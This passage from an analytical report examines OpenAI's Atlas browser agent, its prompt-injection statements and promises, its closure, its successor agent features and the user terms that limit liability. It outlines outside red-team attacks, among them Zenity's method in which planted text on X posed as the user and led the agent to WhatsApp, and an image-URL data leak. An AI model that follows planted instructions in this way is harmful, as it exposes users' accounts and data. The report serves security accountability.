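The outside tests show that $p$ was above zero for some attacks on some dates. They give no information about $q$, which can matter far more. If an injection works 10% of the time, ten million sessions would produce one victim if one session in a million contained an injection, and a thousand victims if one in a thousand did.

$q$ may have been small. Atlas launched only on Macs and offered agent mode to paying subscribers, which limited the number of targets for criminals, and Zenity's full method became public only four days before the browser closed. However, some victims would never have noticed an attack. OpenAI was best placed to estimate $q$, but its November 2025 remark that it had not yet seen significant adoption by attackers came only weeks after the launch.

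## What the statements commit OpenAI to

OpenAI's statements of October and December 2025 contain promises, along with claims of fact, goals and advice to users. OpenAI never promised to publish how often Atlas users ran into injections. In the table, the October column combines the launch post with Stuckey's post from the next day, most of which Willison quoted.

| Kind | October 2025 | December 2025 |
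|---|---|---|
| Claim of fact | Prompt injection is unsolved; OpenAI has red-teamed the agent extensively and added systems to detect attacks | A retrained agent has reached all users; the automated attacker found strategies that people had missed |
| Goal | Users can trust the agent like their "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague or friend" | Users can trust it like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend"; every iteration makes Atlas "meaningfully more secure" |
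| Promise of conduct | "continually monitor and patch any vulnerabilities that we discover"; keep investing heavily in security | Keep investing; share what it can with others; "We'll be sharing more on this work soon" |
| Advice to users | Use logged-out mode where possible; otherwise give narrow tasks on very trusted sites | The same advice on logged-out mode and narrow tasks; check each confirmation request carefully |

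Outsiders can test some of the factual claims. Willison, for example, couldn't get Watch Mode to trigger. The December claim about the retrained agent is harder to check. The Atlas release notes have no entry for that update, probably because the model ran on OpenAI's servers and could change without a browser update. The admission that prompt injection was unsolved needs the least checking because it made the product look worse, although it may also have protected OpenAI from some blame later.

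The goal of colleague-like trust became slightly more modest between the two posts, losing the words "most" and "trustworthy", though that may just be editing. OpenAI didn't explain in either post how anyone would know that it had reached the goal. One could, for instance, send the same planted emails to office workers and to the agent and compare how often each is fooled, but OpenAI proposed no test of this kind.

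OpenAI also wrote in December that it wanted to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly". This is a better goal than trust because the effort an attack takes can be measured. OpenAI could have reported how many attempts, or how much computing power, its attacker needed to find a working injection before and after each Atlas update, but it didn't.

### How the promises held up

OpenAI set no measure for any of the promises and no consequence for breaking them. Only one included a timeframe, which was "soon". Anyone assessing the promises can only compare them with what OpenAI did next.

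| Promise | What OpenAI did | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Patch vulnerabilities it discovers | Separated the agent's clipboard within a week; fixed LayerX's game-page attack; made the agent harder to fool after Zenity's report | Zenity says there is no patch for its method; OpenAI declined the report on embedded pages |
| Keep investing heavily | Built the December attacker, then GPT-Red | OpenAI gave no budget or staffing figure |
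| Share more soon | Published on links in January, Lockdown Mode in February, system design in March and GPT-Red in July | None of these gave a failure rate for Atlas |

The promise to patch is the hardest to judge because it depends on what counts as a vulnerability. OpenAI made it at the end of a paragraph about protecting the agent from hidden malicious instructions, so a reader would naturally take it to cover prompt injection. But the next day Stuckey called prompt injection unsolved, and nobody can patch an unsolved problem like an ordinary software bug. If the promise covered only flaws in the software around the model, OpenAI mostly seems to have kept it, as with the separate clipboard. If it covered the agent's tendency to follow planted instructions, OpenAI could only reduce the problem.

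A promise to invest is weak, since a company can spend a great deal and achieve little. Still, the computing power used to train GPT-Red was a serious commitment.

OpenAI kept its promise to share more, but it was slow to share the part that mattered most. In the December promise, "this work" meant hardening agents with automated red teaming. The post of 28 January 2026, 37 days later, dealt instead with leaks through web addresses. OpenAI's first detailed account of automated red teaming after the promise was the GPT-Red paper, which came 205 days after the promise and six days after OpenAI announced that Atlas would close. By then it could do little to help anyone decide whether to use Atlas.

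The release notes also show little evidence of OpenAI's goal of making Atlas more secure with every iteration. They list 17 updates between the launch and 10 March 2026, and only the separate clipboard is clearly a protection against attacks on the agent. The most notable change to the agent after December made it more persistent with tedious jobs. As of early July, the notes had no entry later than 10 March. OpenAI may well have retrained the agent several times without listing it, as it did in December, but users could not tell.

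In October, Willison had expected that it would "become clear over the next few months" how well the protections worked. Outside testers partly answered that question by breaking them. OpenAI never published a figure for how well they worked in the finished browser.

### What OpenAI left out

To hold OpenAI to its statements, a reader would have needed at least a target failure rate. For example, OpenAI could have said that its best attacker should break fewer than 1% of scenarios within 100 attempts. Testing about 300 scenarios without a break would support that claim with 95% confidence, for attacks like the ones tested.

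A decent argument against such a target is that a company that grades its agent against its own attacker benefits from keeping that attacker weak, because a stronger one would make the published rate look worse. The target would have penalized OpenAI for building GPT-Red. An outside tester avoids some of this problem, and OpenAI later used one. Its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes Gray Swan's estimate of how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. That is close to the right kind of figure, but it came after Atlas had closed, and it measures a model, with safeguards in Astra's case, rather than a browser.

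OpenAI also set no threshold for withdrawing agent mode. It could have committed to turning off signed-in browsing if a working attack stayed open for more than 30 days. Zenity's report would have triggered that rule, since OpenAI took 37 days to acknowledge it. But under such a strict rule, any competent research group could force OpenAI to switch off a feature that people pay for. A milder rule would make logged-out mode the default until OpenAI had a fix, and let users switch back.

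OpenAI built Lockdown Mode, a setting that individual users can turn on to disable certain features. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*, it also disables ChatGPT's shopping agents and its Finances tool. People who know they are targets can use it, but it doesn't establish when a feature is too dangerous for everyone else.

The statements also don't commit OpenAI to regular reporting. OpenAI publishes prompt injection results when it releases a model, and those results describe the model rather than Atlas. When Atlas launched, OpenAI referred users to a system card written for an earlier product.

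OpenAI did not promise in either statement to tell users when an attack had reached them. It said it watched for attack campaigns across all its users, so it might learn of a successful injection that the user never noticed. The retrained agent in the December demo did alert its user to a planted email. But an agent can only warn about attacks it recognises at the time, which leaves out the users who most need a warning.

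Anthropic's help page for Claude in Chrome calls prompt injection the biggest risk facing browser-using AI tools, which is about as candid as OpenAI's admission and just as hard to check. The system card Anthropic published in February 2026 is much more useful because it gives an attack success rate. According to VentureBeat, attacks still succeeded 57.1% of the time after 200 attempts with safeguards in place.

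The card's numbers look far worse than OpenAI's rate of under 4% for GPT-5.6, but they don't show that Claude was easier to attack, because the two companies tested different things and OpenAI averaged over attempts. The card's numbers are more informative because they include the number of attempts and how much the safeguards add, which OpenAI never disclosed for Atlas. Anthropic gives no target or threshold with its figures, so they don't commit the company to anything.

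Companies' own figures on prompt injection are a poor basis for choosing between browser agents as long as each company designs its own test. Gray Swan's 2025 contest tested several companies' models on the same scenarios, and attackers succeeded far more often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro than against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI could have promised to enter each new browser agent in a contest like that and publish the result, and that promise would have been easy to check.

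### Why Atlas closed

OpenAI announced that it was closing Atlas on 9 July 2026, near the end of *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). The post was mainly about ChatGPT Work, an agent that carries out long tasks across a user's apps and files. OpenAI wrote there that its new browser features built on what it had learned from Atlas, but it didn't mention prompt injection. OpenAI's James Sun thanked users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026).

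The reported reasons were commercial. In March, Quartz had relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would combine ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and Atlas in one desktop "superapp" to streamline resources and respond to competition from Anthropic. Built In's *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* recounts that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told staff that the company had become "distracted by side quests" and that fragmentation was slowing it down. OpenAI dropped its Sora video app in the same period. The Decoder listed Atlas among OpenAI products that had been scrapped or hadn't been very successful.

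Security was not among these reasons. The Next Web mentioned that researchers had tricked six AI browsers into leaking credentials, but cited this as a sign that the whole category was still risky. In its help page on the closure, OpenAI raised security only as a reason to stop using a browser that might no longer receive updates.

Security concerns are unlikely to be why OpenAI closed Atlas, since it gave the replacement agents similar access to people's accounts and fewer restrictions. A security motive is still possible, because companies don't always give all their reasons and OpenAI had received Zenity's report two months before the superapp plan became public.

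### Where the agent went

By August 2026, OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* listed three ways for ChatGPT to operate a user's machine. It could use a browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app, the user's own Chrome, or desktop applications directly. OpenAI also ran a browser on its own servers.

| Route | Accounts the agent can reach | Default check |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in browser | Sites the user signs in to inside the app | Asks before using each new website |
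| Chrome extension | Sites the user is signed in to in Chrome | Asks before using each new website |
| Cloud browser | None at first; since 25 August 2026, sites the user signs in to through a special form | Asks before using each new website, and again before bookings and payments |

Several of Atlas's fixed limits disappeared in the move. The Atlas agent couldn't download files, but OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says ChatGPT can, and adds only that it "may ask before saving a file". The Atlas agent also couldn't access other applications on the computer, while ChatGPT can now control them if the user allows it.

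In May, according to OpenAI's *In-app browser*, the built-in browser did not support signed-in pages, cookies or extensions. By July, users could sign in, fill forms automatically and install extensions. But the browser keeps its own cookies, so the agent doesn't start with access to every account the user has open in Chrome. This is an improvement on Atlas, where the agent shared the browser that OpenAI wanted people to use for everything.

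The cloud browser went through the same change. When it launched in July, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explained that it worked only on public pages and that a task would stop if a site required a login or payment. Stuckey had recommended working without accounts wherever possible, and the cloud browser offered no other option until OpenAI changed this less than seven weeks later.

Since 25 August, the cloud browser has paused at login pages and shown the user a form. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* describes the process. A separate model first checks the page for signs of phishing. The user then types the password into the form, which sends it straight to the cloud browser, so the model never sees it. But the site's cookie stays in that browser, and later tasks can use the account without another login. As with the saved passwords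 in Atlas, hiding the password doesn't limit an agent that is already signed in.

Logged-out mode and Watch Mode have no obvious successors under those names. Users can get the effect of logged-out mode by not signing in. Watch Mode is harder to reproduce because the cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer. MacStories, in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, welcomed the feature as a way to hand over tedious work on sites that need a login, and users who want that are unlikely to watch the browser work.

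The new tools instead ask the user to approve each website. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, a user can allow a site for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. This could have interrupted Zenity's attack, in which a comment on X sent the agent to an unfamiliar site and then to WhatsApp. A user who had asked for a newsletter signup might have wondered why the agent wanted to open WhatsApp. Site approval would not protect against a hostile email in a mailbox the user had already approved.

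Users can also turn the question off. In the extension, OpenAI marks that setting "Elevated Risk", a label it introduced in February, and it advises against the equivalent setting in the cloud browser. It applies the same label to letting the agent read browsing history. Users can't grant that access permanently, and OpenAI warns that a malicious page could lead the agent to copy the history somewhere unintended.

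The warnings changed less consistently. The help page for the built-in browser tells users to treat website content "as untrusted" but doesn't explain what might happen otherwise. Notebookcheck quotes OpenAI's documentation for the cloud browser as saying that its safeguards "do not eliminate every risk". In September, OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* mentioned prompt injection by name. Site tools are functions that a website offers the agent so that it can update a document or a shopping cart without clicking through the page.

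The site tools page also contains OpenAI's most specific commitment to users of these products. OpenAI writes that a website's instructions "cannot authorize" ChatGPT to hand over data or do anything sensitive in the user's name. ChatGPT must ask immediately before sending sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the task. This rule addresses the failure in the WhatsApp attack, where the injected text posed as the user and gave permission in advance.

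It is also easy to check, because a single counterexample would disprove it. OpenAI doesn't explain whether code or the model enforces the rule, so it's unclear how far to trust the word "cannot." If the model decides when to ask, Zenity has already shown how someone might persuade it not to.

In late November 2026, more than three months after Atlas had stopped working, OpenAI's general page on prompt injection still included advice to use logged-out mode in Atlas for holiday research. The principle behind the advice remains sound, but people could no longer follow it in Atlas.

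The security company Rapid7 publicly lists one flaw in the new products under the standard vulnerability identifier CVE-2026-14898. It affected the Mac version of the Codex desktop app, which OpenAI turned into the new ChatGPT app in July. A prompt injection could leak private data through the address of an image. Safe URL was meant to prevent such leaks in ChatGPT, but it evidently had not covered every product.

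The record names the product, explains how the attack worked and notes that nobody is known to have used it, which is most of what an affected user would want to know. This format suits a flaw that a programmer can fix, but there is no equally tidy way to record that a model will sometimes follow malicious instructions in a well-written email.

### Who bears the loss

OpenAI writes much less about trust in its contract with users than in its blog posts. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, offer the service "as is" and give no warranty that content will be secure. They exclude liability for indirect losses, including lost data, and cap OpenAI's liability for everything else at the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, which a fraudulent bank transfer could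 easily exceed.

OpenAI gives users even less protection for preview features. Its *Service terms*, in the version of 13 November 2026, disclaim all warranties for these features as far as the law allows. If the clause was the same while Atlas was running, it covered agent mode, which OpenAI launched as a preview.

The service terms now also make users responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf, for any transactions, and for supervising agents in proportion to the possible consequences. Users must monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, an automated log of changes to companies' terms, dates this clause to 30 September 2026, so it didn't apply to Atlas.

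The clause doesn't mention hijacked agents, and its wording is open to dispute. An agent that forwards tax documents to a criminal is using the user's account, but it is arguably not acting on the user's behalf. OpenAI could reply that the user chose what access to give the agent and was supposed to supervise it. Under either reading, the user has to deal with the loss first. The terms refer users to their bank for help with payments, but a document leak can't be reversed the way a payment can be refunded.

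Recovering money from OpenAI would also be slow. The terms require private arbitration for most disputes, unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating an account, and they prohibit class actions. That prohibition matters for prompt injection because one injection can affect many people at once. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers filed similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service would handle them in batches of up to 50. Individuals can still use small claims courts.

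The terms also state that they are the entire agreement between OpenAI and the user. Under that wording, nothing in the October or December posts is part of the contract, including the promises to patch, invest and share more. The contract did require OpenAI to give advance notice before discontinuing Atlas, and it gave about 30 days. Few of its other commitments carry a consequence, but here the terms also require OpenAI to refund anything prepaid and unused.

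These limits don't apply equally everywhere. OpenAI has separate terms for businesses and for people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and it acknowledges that some countries and states don't allow such disclaimers. Press coverage of the two statements and of the closure quotes security researchers and analysts, but no regulator, court or lawyer applying consumer or liability law to what OpenAI said. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI's public statement that people should one day be able to trust an agent as they would a colleague would carry any legal weight against terms that tell users to supervise it.
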